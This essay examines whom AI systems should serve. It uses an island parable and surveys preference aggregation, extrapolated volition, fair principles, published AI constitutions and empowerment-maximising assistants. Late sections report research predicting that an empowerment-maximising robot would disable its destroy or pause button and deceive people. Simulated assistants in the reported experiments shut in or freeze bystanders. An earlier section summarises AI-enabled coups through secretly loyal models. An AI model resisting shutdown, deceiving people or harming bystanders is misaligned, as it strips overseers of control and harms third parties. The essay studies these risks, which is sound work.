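A system that followed Ada's intentions would know that she doesn't want it to kill the seabirds when she asks for quiet. But her intentions may be mistaken or cruel, and a fast system will face choices that she never thought about. It could try to infer her preferences from her behaviour instead, but many preferences can explain the same behaviour. If Ada shuts her window whenever Di drums, she may hate the noise or feel the evening draught. Her everyday behaviour also won't show what she would want in a rare emergency such as a shipwreck.

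Even a system that understood Ada perfectly would not protect Di. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why this matters for whole countries. Seizing power has always required help from many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers. Because they can refuse, a would-be dictator has to worry about what they will accept. If AI systems can do their jobs, he no longer needs their help.

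Davidson and his co-authors identify three things that make such a coup more likely. AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader. For example, an army of robots might take orders only from the president. AI systems might also be secretly loyal to someone at an AI company who trained them to seem neutral while serving him. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

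Ada can use her system to take away the drums without Cy's help. Bo still knows exactly whom to blame, but blaming her achieves nothing unless a court, an election or an employer can make her stop. So the argument from clear responsibility works only while somebody has power over the person responsible.

One could reply that the system should serve a good person, or a small group of wise people. A good ruler might protect Di better than a bad committee would. But the others would have to know in advance that this person is good and will remain so. They would also have to worry about who comes next, because a system that serves whoever owns the island would also serve Ada's heir, who may love engines and hate prayer.

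The danger comes from loyalty combined with power over other people, so this isn't an argument against an assistant that writes Ada's letters and takes orders only from her. To reduce the danger, Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers forbid their systems to help with coups, including coups by the developers' own leaders. They also recommend testing for secret loyalties and giving several independent institutions access to the most capable systems.

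### Combining everyone's preferences

If the system shouldn't favour Ada, it could give equal weight to everyone. John Harsanyi developed the best-known version of this idea. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he distinguished a person's personal preferences, which usually favour herself, her family and her friends, from her moral preferences. Her moral preferences are the ones she has on the rare occasions when she makes herself take an impartial view.

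To find out what she would prefer impartially, he imagined her choosing between societies in which she had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. Suppose the system offers the islanders two plans. One is silence, with a splendid soundproof chapel for Bo and a quiet helicopter for Cy. The other allows noise outside certain hours. The numbers below measure how good each plan is for each resident.

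| Plan | Ada | Bo | Cy | Di | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence with compensation | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Quiet hours | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.25 |

Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four residents would expect 6.5 from silence and 6.25 from quiet hours. Harsanyi's chooser maximizes the average, so she would choose silence even though Di would get nothing from it.

Harsanyi answered the complaint that this is reckless by saying that his numbers already reflect how much risk a person would take to avoid each outcome. If losing the drums is so terrible that nobody would accept a one in four chance of it, Di's figure should be far below zero, and silence will lose. This is a good answer to the claim that averages ignore risk. But Di may still object that the others would gamble with her position and she wouldn't, or that a gain for Ada can't make up for a loss to her.

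Harsanyi also gave a more technical argument in 1955, which AI researchers often cite. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out its assumptions before criticising it. The argument assumes that each person's preferences about uncertain outcomes are consistent enough for us to represent them with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. It assumes the same about the AI system. It also assumes that people agree about the probabilities, and that whenever everyone prefers one option to another, so does the system. It then follows that the system must rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

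U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here x is an outcome, U₁ to Uₙ are the people's utility functions, and each w is a fixed weight. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A system that gave Ada a weight of 97 and each of the others a weight of 1 would satisfy every assumption. Harsanyi needed his separate argument about the impartial chooser to make the weights equal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the assumptions, since people often can't rank their options and we have no agreed way to compare one person's utility with another's. They also think a single system could not realistically work out and satisfy everyone's preferences, for much the same reasons that central planning of economies has failed. Finally, they doubt that any developer able to build such a system would have the incentive to make it impartial, and think a project that promised to serve humanity would probably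 end up serving its creators.

Even a perfect calculation might give the wrong result, because some preferences seem not to deserve any weight. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks decent people give some weight to what others want simply because they want it. But he thinks a theory on which only preferences matter fails in cases involving sadists, people who love paperclips, and people who don't exist yet.

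Suppose millions of people on the mainland would enjoy knowing that Di was miserable. Even if their individual preferences are weak, together they may outweigh hers. Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought utilitarianism expressed goodwill among members of a moral community, and saw no reason why that goodwill should include helping one member hurt another. The exclusion is surely right, but it means that the theory no longer counts all of people's preferences. The exclusion also doesn't help Di against Ada, since Ada bears her no malice.

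Paperclip-lovers are harder to exclude. A million sincere, kindly people overseas might want someone to melt down the island's buildings for paperclips, even though they would never visit or find out whether it happened. If we simply add up preferences, enough of these people could outweigh Bo's wish to keep his chapel. Harsanyi could say that only well-informed preferences count, but information may not change their minds.

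A powerful system might also be able to create new people or minds. It could raise average satisfaction by filling the island with beings who want only for the tide to come in, since they would always get what they want. If it counted the preferences of everyone it could create, it would get no guidance, because for every possible drummer there is a possible person who hates drums. If it counted only those who come to exist, whoever decided which minds to create could decide the result.

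None of this shows that preferences don't matter. When a choice affects only the people whose preferences we count, as when the four of them choose a colour for the ferry, adding up those preferences seems fine.

### Acting on what people would want

A proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky goes beyond people's present preferences. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition.

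To extrapolate a volition is to work out what someone would want under better conditions. For a whole population, the procedure has several parts.

1. The system works out what people would want if they knew more, as in Fred's case.
2. It works out what they would want if they thought faster and better. A man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
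3. It takes into account who they wish they were. Suppose that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become less hateful. His volition doesn't include killing Steve.
4. It lets people influence one another, since nobody grows up alone in a padded cell.
5. It acts where the resulting wishes agree. People's own wishes also determine which of their desires to include and how to interpret the result, so the procedure could end up rewriting itself.

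The system also has to track how reliable its conclusions are. Yudkowsky uses three measures. *Spread* is high when a person's future wishes are unpredictable, as Bo's would be if he might either keep or lose his faith. *Muddle* is high when someone contradicts himself, for example by wanting a banana only if he can't have one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as he is now.

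Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one among 60%. The system also needs more agreement to bring about a specific future than to prevent one. For example, if people's distant future selves would love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason to protect the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now. When people's wishes are too chaotic, the system should leave the matter open, call a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

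This protects Di better than adding up preferences would. A completely silent island is a very specific future, so the system would need strong agreement to create it, and Di's clear objection would count heavily against it. Three more residents who shared Ada's ideal could outweigh Di under Hare's theory, but they wouldn't easily produce the agreement the system would need.

The residents' volitions might agree on some things, such as putting a fence round the well. If they disagreed about noise, the system would leave that question to them. That would favour Ada, who still owns the island and might legally evict Di. Someone who already has an advantage may be quite happy for a powerful system to do nothing.

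### Why not use the programmers' own values?

Well-meaning programmers could save a lot of trouble by writing down what they think is good for a system to promote, but they may come to regret what they wrote. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. We would regret that now, and people in the future may regret our instructions just as much. Programmers who wrote in "liberal democratic values" might want to change their definition after a little more discussion, but they would be stuck with their first attempt.

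This argument gives programmers a reason to extrapolate their own wishes, but no reason to include anyone else's. Carlsmith notes that including other people requires further values, and Yudkowsky appeals to several, such as fairness, not being a jerk, and acting as you would want others to act if they had built the system. He also appeals to the benefits of cooperation. If every team planned to build the same thing, they would have less reason to race one another to build it first.

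Arbital considers a cynical but bad argument that the programmers might as well make themselves emperors of the Earth, since whatever they choose will be their own choice and so equally selfish. Someone with bread chooses what to do with it whether they eat it all or share it, but eating it all is more selfish.

Extrapolating other people's wishes is also risky. Yudkowsky writes that in everyday life, a helpful person shouldn't act on a guess about a friend's volition that the friend wouldn't readily accept, because we are too bad at such guesses and too fond of interfering with other people for their own good. If Bo has heard the argument against his vow and still disagrees, a helpful person should accept his decision. But Yudkowsky thinks a system that can grant any wish needs different precautions, because simply obeying Fred could be as deadly as shooting him.

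Suppose the system concludes that Bo would give up his faith if he knew more. If he protests, the system can treat his protest as the mistake it has already corrected. The higher standard for specific positive changes gives him some protection, and a system that used its conclusions only to veto disasters would give him more. Carlsmith also reports that Yudkowsky recommends the proposal only to people who are extremely confident that they can make a very advanced system pursue a complicated aim, which rules out trying it on Bo with a system that might misread him.

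The programmers must also decide whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky's proposal includes all humans and nobody else, so the seabirds would count only as far as people would care about them on reflection. Carlsmith argues that if we came to share the world with AI systems that mattered morally, the reasons for including all humans would seem to apply to those systems too. Excluding them because their values differ from ours would be awkward, since the programmers could exclude many humans for the same reason.

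### How much agreement to expect

Extrapolation gives a system little to act on if people would still disagree afterward. Arguments about perfectly coherent villains don't settle how far real people would converge. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most of the people who will have power in the future would come to understand accurately what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it.

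These are separate requirements. Everyone on the island could agree on a false view, or Ada could come to see that silence was unfair and still prefer it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill start from the view that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible. This doesn't mean we will fail to reach one. As Forethought points out, very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because designers aimed at flight. The analogy helps only up to a point, because people with different moral views may disagree about whether a society has failed, while engineers can tell when an aircraft has crashed.

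In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say that we are very unlikely to reach a near-best future by default, so people would have to try hard to bring one about. They also consider what happens if only some people's moral views converge, and groups with different views compromise and trade.

Trade works well when people care most about different things. If Ada mainly wants quiet in the valley where she lives, and Di mainly wants a hall to drum in, each can have nearly everything she wants. Trade works badly if Ada can't bear the thought of drumming anywhere. It also rewards people who start with more, and it can reward threats. Di might start drumming at three in the morning so that Ada will pay her to stop. A system that enforced every bargain would need some rule about which offers are fair.

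### Protecting what everyone needs

A system could protect interests people already share, without waiting for their aims to agree. Gabriel sees advantages in a system that serves people's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them. Most accounts of well-being include health, security, food, shelter, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth. People disagree about the details, but much less than they disagree about which aims are rational.

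Interests also help where preferences, even informed ones, are harmful. A system that served Cy's informed preferences might help him hurt himself or Di, which would be less likely if it protected both their interests. Gabriel therefore proposes, as a rough condition for acceptable AI, that it shouldn't act against human interests.

But he doesn't think interests are enough, as his scapegoat example shows. The system also needs a way to weigh one person's interests against another's, and to decide whether to include animals and people not yet born. Some people think nature has a value of its own, which a list of human interests would leave out.

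The outcome on the island depends on which interests the list includes. A list of only health, food and shelter would allow the silent island, as Feinberg's welfare interests would. If the list also includes living by one's own aims, the system has to accommodate both Di's drums and Ada's quiet. A short list is easy to agree on but protects too little, and extending it to protect more brings back many of the disagreements it was meant to avoid.

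MacAskill applies a similar idea to whole societies. He uses the word "viatopia" for a state of society from which people could still reach many good futures, even though it isn't ideal itself. A viatopia requires only that we avoid catastrophe, keep our options open, let different moral views flourish, and make important decisions thoughtfully. We don't need to know now what the best society is like, as we would for a utopia. Similarly, a student who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that she should stay healthy and finish school.

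This aim appeals to people who expect to learn more. On the island, the system would refuse to blast away the sea cliffs, because nobody could put them back. It would prevent Ada from permanently locking in her present wishes, and make sure that children heard both drums and silence.

Keeping futures open can still harm people living now. Suppose Ada proposes ten years of silence, after which everyone will vote. Nearly every future would still be possible in ten years, but Di would have lost ten years of drumming. A defender of viatopia can reply that a society in which one resident silences the others isn't letting different views flourish. That reply seems right, but it relies on a principle about how to treat people now rather than on how many futures remain open.

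The future can stay only so open, because every important choice rules out some options. A system that prevented all irreversible choices would stop Bo from taking a lifelong vow and Cy from having children, so someone has to decide which options are worth keeping.

### Principles that people with different values could accept

Gabriel wants designers to look for fair principles, which can combine several of the earlier targets. For example, a system could follow its user's instructions unless this would harm someone else, just as Mill would let people do as they like unless they harm others. Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles.

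One proposal is to look for principles that people already accept for different reasons, such as human rights. Some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, others because rights reduce suffering. Rights not to suffer violence have wide support, but they specify what a system should avoid rather than what it should do. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance, but fewer people support them.

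People can also agree on a word while disagreeing about what it means. Ada and Di could both sign a declaration in favour of fairness if Ada thought it fair for the owner to decide. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI and found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but that interpretations of these ideas differed greatly. More of the guidelines came from companies than from any other source, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia had little part in writing them.

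Another proposal is to ask what people would choose for AI from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and would forbid it to do things that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want humans to be able to control it, and might require it to benefit the worst-off people most.

People could also choose the principles by discussing and voting on them. They could settle the most important rules this way and let the system work out the minor ones. The island's residents, for example, might vote on whether anyone can ban another person's main pursuit, and leave the ferry timetable to the system.

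In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling develop this approach into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. Different groups of people affected by a system make competing claims on it, and Gabriel and Keeling argue that it should follow principles that are fair to all of them. Similarly, in an earlier report, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues argue that an assistant should respond to the claims of its users, its developers and society. Ada is the only user of her system, but Bo, Cy and Di have claims on it because they have to live with what it does.

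Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest aligning each system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, and it helps people make hard choices without pretending to know the answer. It lets people's values change without manipulating them, and it refuses to help them harm others.

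They argue that some training already works like this. When raters compare two chatbot answers, they usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which they would personally like to receive. On this view, their judgments are evidence about a standard. This fairly describes what developers ask raters to do, although raters' own preferences can still affect how they apply the standard.

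One objection is that people won't agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system can sometimes follow rules people *would* agree to, so they don't have to negotiate everything. People also don't need to agree where a system barely affects anyone else, so Ada's assistant can follow different standards from Di's. And a few rules should be easier to agree on than a scale for comparing everybody's preferences.

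The reply about separate systems works for Ada's letters and Di's diary, but not for noise, because one person's noise reaches the other. If Ada's assistant builds a wall and Di's builds a bigger amplifier, Ada and Di will both be worse off than if they had agreed on quiet hours. They need a common rule, but Ada has less reason to agree to one if her system is stronger than Di's. So this approach depends on giving people roughly fair bargaining positions before they negotiate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this and call for new political institutions as well as new techniques.

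### Respecting boundaries

Carlsmith approaches the same problem through the liberal tradition of letting people do as they like within their own sphere. He imagines kind, law-abiding people who love paperclips and spend their own money filling their houses and gardens with boxes of them. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but that doesn't entitle anyone to stop them, just as it wouldn't for a stamp collector or a Mormon.

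He calls a preference "meddling" if it concerns what other people do within their own sphere. Ada's wish to stop Di drumming in a soundproof cellar is meddling, but her wish not to hear the drums in her bedroom isn't. This is why the system should take the second wish much more seriously, however strong the first is.

Boundaries don't protect everything that happens behind them. Nobody may torture a child, even in their own home, and Carlsmith would extend the same protection to digital minds that can suffer. But preventing cruelty is very different from taking over someone's garden because you could make better use of it.

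The approach has an awkward result on the island because Ada owns it. If property determines whose sphere is whose, Bo prays and Di drums in Ada's sphere, so respecting boundaries means giving her the silence she wants. Avoiding this requires limits on what owners may do to the people who live on their land. Carlsmith admits that it is very difficult to say when something becomes someone's and when others may tax it. He also denies that liberal tolerance is neutral, since it requires a judgment about which differences people must put up with.

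Boundaries also don't guarantee a good future. Suppose the paperclip-lovers become richer and more powerful by honest means, until most of the resources in the universe go into paperclips, while everyone else still has a large and secure garden. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different problem from someone killing other people and taking their things. We may compete with the paperclip-lovers for resources, but we can't treat them as invaders.

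### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

AI companies have started to publish principles of this kind for their own models. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be a presence that people of many traditions and worldviews would have reason to welcome. Where possible, Claude should act in ways that a wide variety of people could reasonably accept, and help them on their own terms. Anthropic adds that this doesn't mean being bland or never taking a position.

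The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more emphasis on not steering users. They tell models to have no agenda of their own, to approach controversial questions from an objective point of view by default, and to help people reach their own conclusions. This suits a chatbot explaining an election to one person. Anthropic's wording gives more guidance when a request also affects people outside the conversation, such as Di.

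The two companies also deal with power differently. People seizing power have always needed many others to help them. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of those helpers and to refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the person gaining it is using a fair process, can be held to account, and is acting openly. Helping with the most extreme attempts to seize control is one of a few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument.

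OpenAI states a broader commitment that humanity should control how people use AI and how companies shape its behaviour. It says it won't allow anyone to use its models for mass surveillance, or to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. These rules would cover many of the things a coup requires, but they give a model less explicit guidance on how to tell a legitimate gain in power from an illegitimate one.

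Ada's request would be a hard case under either document. She bought the island legally and is open about what she wants, but nobody on the island can hold her to account. A model might help her if it considered only her legal rights, but might refuse if it also considered whether Di could appeal to anyone.

Published principles are useful because outsiders can criticise them and compare them with what a model does. They don't show that training has worked, or that every version of a model follows them. Someone who gave a model a secret loyalty would have no reason to change the published document, so the other islanders would need a way to test Ada's system as well as read its rules.

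## Serving people by widening what they can do

A system with good principles still has to find out what people want before it can help them, and it may get this wrong. Some researchers have therefore built assistants that increase what a person can bring about, whatever the person's goal is, without trying to learn that goal. These assistants are the closest engineers have come to a system that serves a higher-order interest.

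In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) imagine heavy objects blocking someone's way down a hallway. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or it could clear a path and let them walk. Clearing a path leaves the person in charge and doesn't require the robot to know which room they are heading for.

### Measuring what a person can bring about

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that they called empowerment. It is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the state they later end up in. Mutual information measures how much you learn about one thing by finding out another. So a person has high empowerment if doing different things would reliably lead to different results. In symbols,

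E(s) = max over p(A | s) of I(A; S | s)

I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)

The person's present state is s, A is a sequence of actions of a fixed length, and S is the state at the end of it. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. H(S | s) is our uncertainty about the final state before we know what the person does, and H(S | A, s) is the uncertainty that remains once we know. Empowerment is the largest value of I over all possible p(A | s), the probabilities with which the person chooses each sequence.

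The person doesn't ever have to choose in the way that gives this largest value. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that the measure concerns how an agent could affect the world, not what it does.

The calculation is simple in a deterministic world, where the same actions always lead to the same state. Knowing the actions then leaves no uncertainty, so H(S | A, s) is zero. H(S | s) is largest when all N reachable states are equally likely, which makes it log₂ N. If nothing the person does makes any difference, N is 1 and their empowerment is zero.

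Suppose Bo can reach four rooms in a building. The chapel is locked, and so are four other rooms that share a lock. An assistant can open either lock, but not both.

| What the assistant opens | Rooms Bo can reach | Bo's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 bits |
| The chapel | 5 | about 2.32 bits |
| The four other rooms | 8 | 3 bits |

The assistant opens the four other rooms, though Bo wants only the chapel.

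The result depends on what we count as a different state. If the four rooms are identical broom cupboards, we might treat them as one state, and the two choices would then tie at five. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future an agent tries to control. Someone has to choose the sensor, and that choice can affect which door opens.

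Some evidence suggests that people care about this kind of control. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) mentions studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

### Assistants that don't know the goal

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a simulated person trying to reach a goal square on a grid. Heavy blocks trapped the person, and an assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. They compared this assistant with one that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. Each condition had 100 trials with randomly placed goals.

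When the person started in the centre with a block on every side, goal inference always worked if the assistant considered only two possible goals and one of them was right. Its success rate fell to 55% if neither was right, and to 50% if the assistant considered every square on the grid. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue about the goal, and neither of them made any more progress.

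The empowering assistant succeeded every time without knowing the person's goal. But the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 for goal inference at its best.

Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. An AI copilot could override the player's controls. The copilot received rewards for successful landings but no information about the site's location. One version also received a bonus for empowerment, which the researchers approximated by simulating ten random futures and measuring how widely the final positions varied. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with the empowering one, which tended to slow and steady the craft.

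This is good evidence that the approach can help real people, although the copilot was guided by both empowerment and the game's goal of landing. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing.

Their approximation also did badly on harder problems. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, found that on grids with more blocks it did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They proposed a method that learns from experience which future states tend to follow which actions, and tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. No real people took part, and the other cook was a program that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored about 91 with the new assistant, 39 with an assistant that inferred the cook's goals, 5 with Du's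 approximation and 69 with random moves. Since random moves beat the goal-inferring assistant, it can't have been a very strong baseline there.

The new method maximizes what Myers and colleagues call effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states given how the person actually behaves. They proved that, for an assistant that looks far enough ahead,

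√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward

Here β measures how consistently the person picks better options over worse ones, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. If effective empowerment is high, the person's average reward can't be very low. The proof assumes that the person could eventually reach any state and their possible goals are spread evenly over all the states.

The second assumption matters in Bo's case. If he were equally likely to want any of the nine rooms, opening the four would give him an 8/9 chance of reaching the one he wanted, while opening the chapel would give him only a 5/9 chance. Opening the four rooms is therefore the right choice on average, but it is wrong for Bo because he wants one particular room.

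Measuring empowerment from a person's actual behaviour doesn't solve this problem, and may create another. If Bo always walked straight to the chapel, his actions wouldn't vary, so his effective empowerment would be zero even though he got exactly what he wanted. *Active Inference* (2026) similarly observes that an agent's empowerment shrinks once it chooses its actions to satisfy its preferences. An assistant that maximized effective empowerment could have a reason to make Bo less devoted.

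Researchers have also tried the idea on language models. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), coding assistants learned from 4,138 examples based on Python programs that people had submitted to a programming contest site. Another language model played the human programmer. The paper reports that the empowering assistants did better than every alternative tested on measures including the share of problems solved at the first attempt. This suggests the approach can work outside small grids. But everyone in a programming contest wants a program that passes the tests, so the result is little evidence about people whose aims differ.

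### Counting goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace mutual information with a count of the goals that a person can achieve. Their measure of a person's power is

W = log₂ (sum over goals g of V(g)^ζ)

V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if g were their goal. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 (the suggested value is 2), which makes reliable options count for more than unreliable ones.

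Suppose Di can choose between two certain outcomes. The newer measure's sum is 1² + 1² = 2, so her power is 1 bit. Now suppose she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different possible outcomes. She can give each of the four outcomes a probability of at most 1/2, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and her power is zero. Klyubin's measure gives 1 bit in both cases, because knowing her choice reduces our uncertainty about the outcome by the same amount. The newer measure is closer to what people usually mean by being able to get what they want.

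It also allows for human error. As a menu gets longer, people more often pick something they didn't want, so beyond some point adding an option reduces their power. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1), where β again measures how well the person chooses. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about six options.

Since the measure depends on what a person knows, a system has a reason to tell people how it will respond to them, for example by labelling its buttons. If the assistant promised to open whichever lock Bo named, he could reach any of the nine rooms, which would give him log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. That is more than either lock would give him if the assistant chose for him, so an assistant that could make this promise would let Bo decide, and he would get his chapel.

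The tests so far are small. In one, a locked door separated a person from the rest of a simulated grid, and a robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. It did this in all five training runs without knowing where the person wanted to go. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives much of its measure from explicit axioms but leaves further experiments to another paper.

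Their analysis also predicts some disturbing behaviour. A robot that could disable its own buttons would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. If it thought it was helping enough, it might disable the pause button too. It might also deceive people about one another when doing so would help them achieve more. For example, it could tell Ada and Di each that the other had already agreed to quiet hours.

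Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power. But the system itself judges whether they do. If it overestimates how helpful it is, it could remove the pause button when people most need it.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Most of these experiments involve one person and one assistant, but homes and hospitals contain other people. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies how the assistance affects them. For example, a hospital robot might assist a nurse while patients and other staff move around the same ward.

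They built simulated grids, each containing an assistant, the user it helps, and a bystander. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, and in some grids they must touch a key first. In the main examples they share a goal square that both can occupy at once, so both can succeed. The assistant has no information about their goals and acts only to increase the user's empowerment.

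In one grid, the user starts in a corner, trapped by boxes. The assistant frees the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which shuts the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box, but its objective didn't account for the bystander and so didn't favor this harmless solution.

In another grid, the assistant could move boxes from a distance and freeze the bystander for four steps. During training it learned to use the freeze more and more, and as it did, the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell. This may be because people in these grids can't walk through one another, so a frozen bystander is less likely to get in the way.

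To check whether this was peculiar to one measure, Yang and colleagues tried three others: how widely the user's final positions varied, how many states the user could reach, and the entropy of those states. With all four measures, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in all four example grids.

They also generated 110 versions of the hallway grid by moving the keys and goals. The empowerment-maximizing assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the four exceptions the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box into place. The harm also occurred when the user and the bystander had different goals.

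These figures don't measure how often a real assistant would harm bystanders. All 110 versions have the same walls and starting positions, and Yang and colleagues designed the original grid by hand. They say the effect requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can use at a time. But bottlenecks are common wherever people share a place. On the island, the harbour has one jetty and the helicopter has one seat left. A system that widened only Ada's options might keep both permanently free for her, even if she never asked it to.

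The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 versions where the bystander had lost out, and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less than with an assistant that served only the user.

Yang and colleagues see this as a serious drawback because the assistant's job is to help the user, but they acknowledge that an assistant that accepts this drawback may fit society's values better. The second view seems right in a hospital, since a nurse isn't entitled to a robot that shuts patients in their rooms, even if it makes her rounds much faster.

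### Comparing several people's power

Simply adding up bits can still be unfair. Suppose Di has two options and Ada has eight, so Di has 1 bit and Ada has 3. A system could take away one of Di's options and raise Ada's to 64. Di would then have no choice left, but the total would rise from 4 bits to 6.

Heitzig and Potham designed their rule to prevent this. With their recommended settings, and when every option is certain to work, the system compares situations at a given moment by adding up 1/N for everyone, where N is the number of options a person has. A lower total is better. Here the total would rise from 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.625, to 1 + 1/64, or about 1.02, so the system would refuse. No increase in Ada's options could change that, because Di alone would add 1 to the new total, which is already more than 0.625.

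The rule keeps Di from losing her last option, but she could still lose the one she cares about most. Suppose she and Ada have 100 options each, and one of Di's is playing the drums. The total is 1/100 + 1/100, or 0.02. If the island were silent, Di would lose the drums, but Ada would gain two options, sleeping with the window open and recording birdsong. The total would fall to 1/99 + 1/102, or about 0.0199, and because the rule favors a lower total, the system would choose silence.

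### What a better measure could fix

Several of these failures come from the particular measure used. Klyubin's measure treats a choice between coin tosses like a choice between certain outcomes, and counting goals instead corrects this. Choosing sensibly which states to count can keep broom cupboards from outweighing a chapel. The assistant that blocks the hallway fails because its designers told it to help only one person. A system that learned only the user's wishes might fail in the same way.

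It is harder to detect when a system changes what people want. If it gradually led Di to prefer quiet but left the drums where they were, she could still reach them, so her empowerment as Klyubin defines it would stay the same. This has an advantage, since a system that maximized this measure would gain nothing by changing her mind. But the interest Rawls describes includes forming and revising one's aims, and a count of reachable states leaves that out. A better measure might include it, though designers would then have to say when a change of mind is Di's own.

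Commitments are a problem for the idea itself, because people often want options so that they can eventually use one and give up the rest. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a child has fewer choices about where to go on holiday, and that nobody wants an assistant that stops people from having children. The hovering spacecraft is a small example of the same problem, because it can reach fewer places once it has landed.

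Heitzig and Potham partly avoid this difficulty. Their system would sometimes ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. In one simple model, where people give the wrong command 10% of the time, it asks twice. It then obeys, because never obeying would take away the option of making the commitment. Bo could therefore take his vow, but the system would still have some reason to delay it, since he would have fewer options afterwards.

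Any measure that treats all goals alike also understates how much losing her drums would matter to Di. It counts the loss as one option in a hundred, even if drumming is what Williams would call a ground project. Designers could give important options more weight, but they would then have to learn what matters to Di, which these assistants were meant to avoid. They could instead use a general list of important freedoms, but Heitzig and Potham doubt that anyone could easily compile one, and drumming probably wouldn't be on it.

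Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, since goal inference worked best when the assistant had a short and accurate list of goals. Bo can tell the assistant that he wants the chapel. For a stranger who has just landed and can't yet make herself understood, opening the four rooms is still the better guess.
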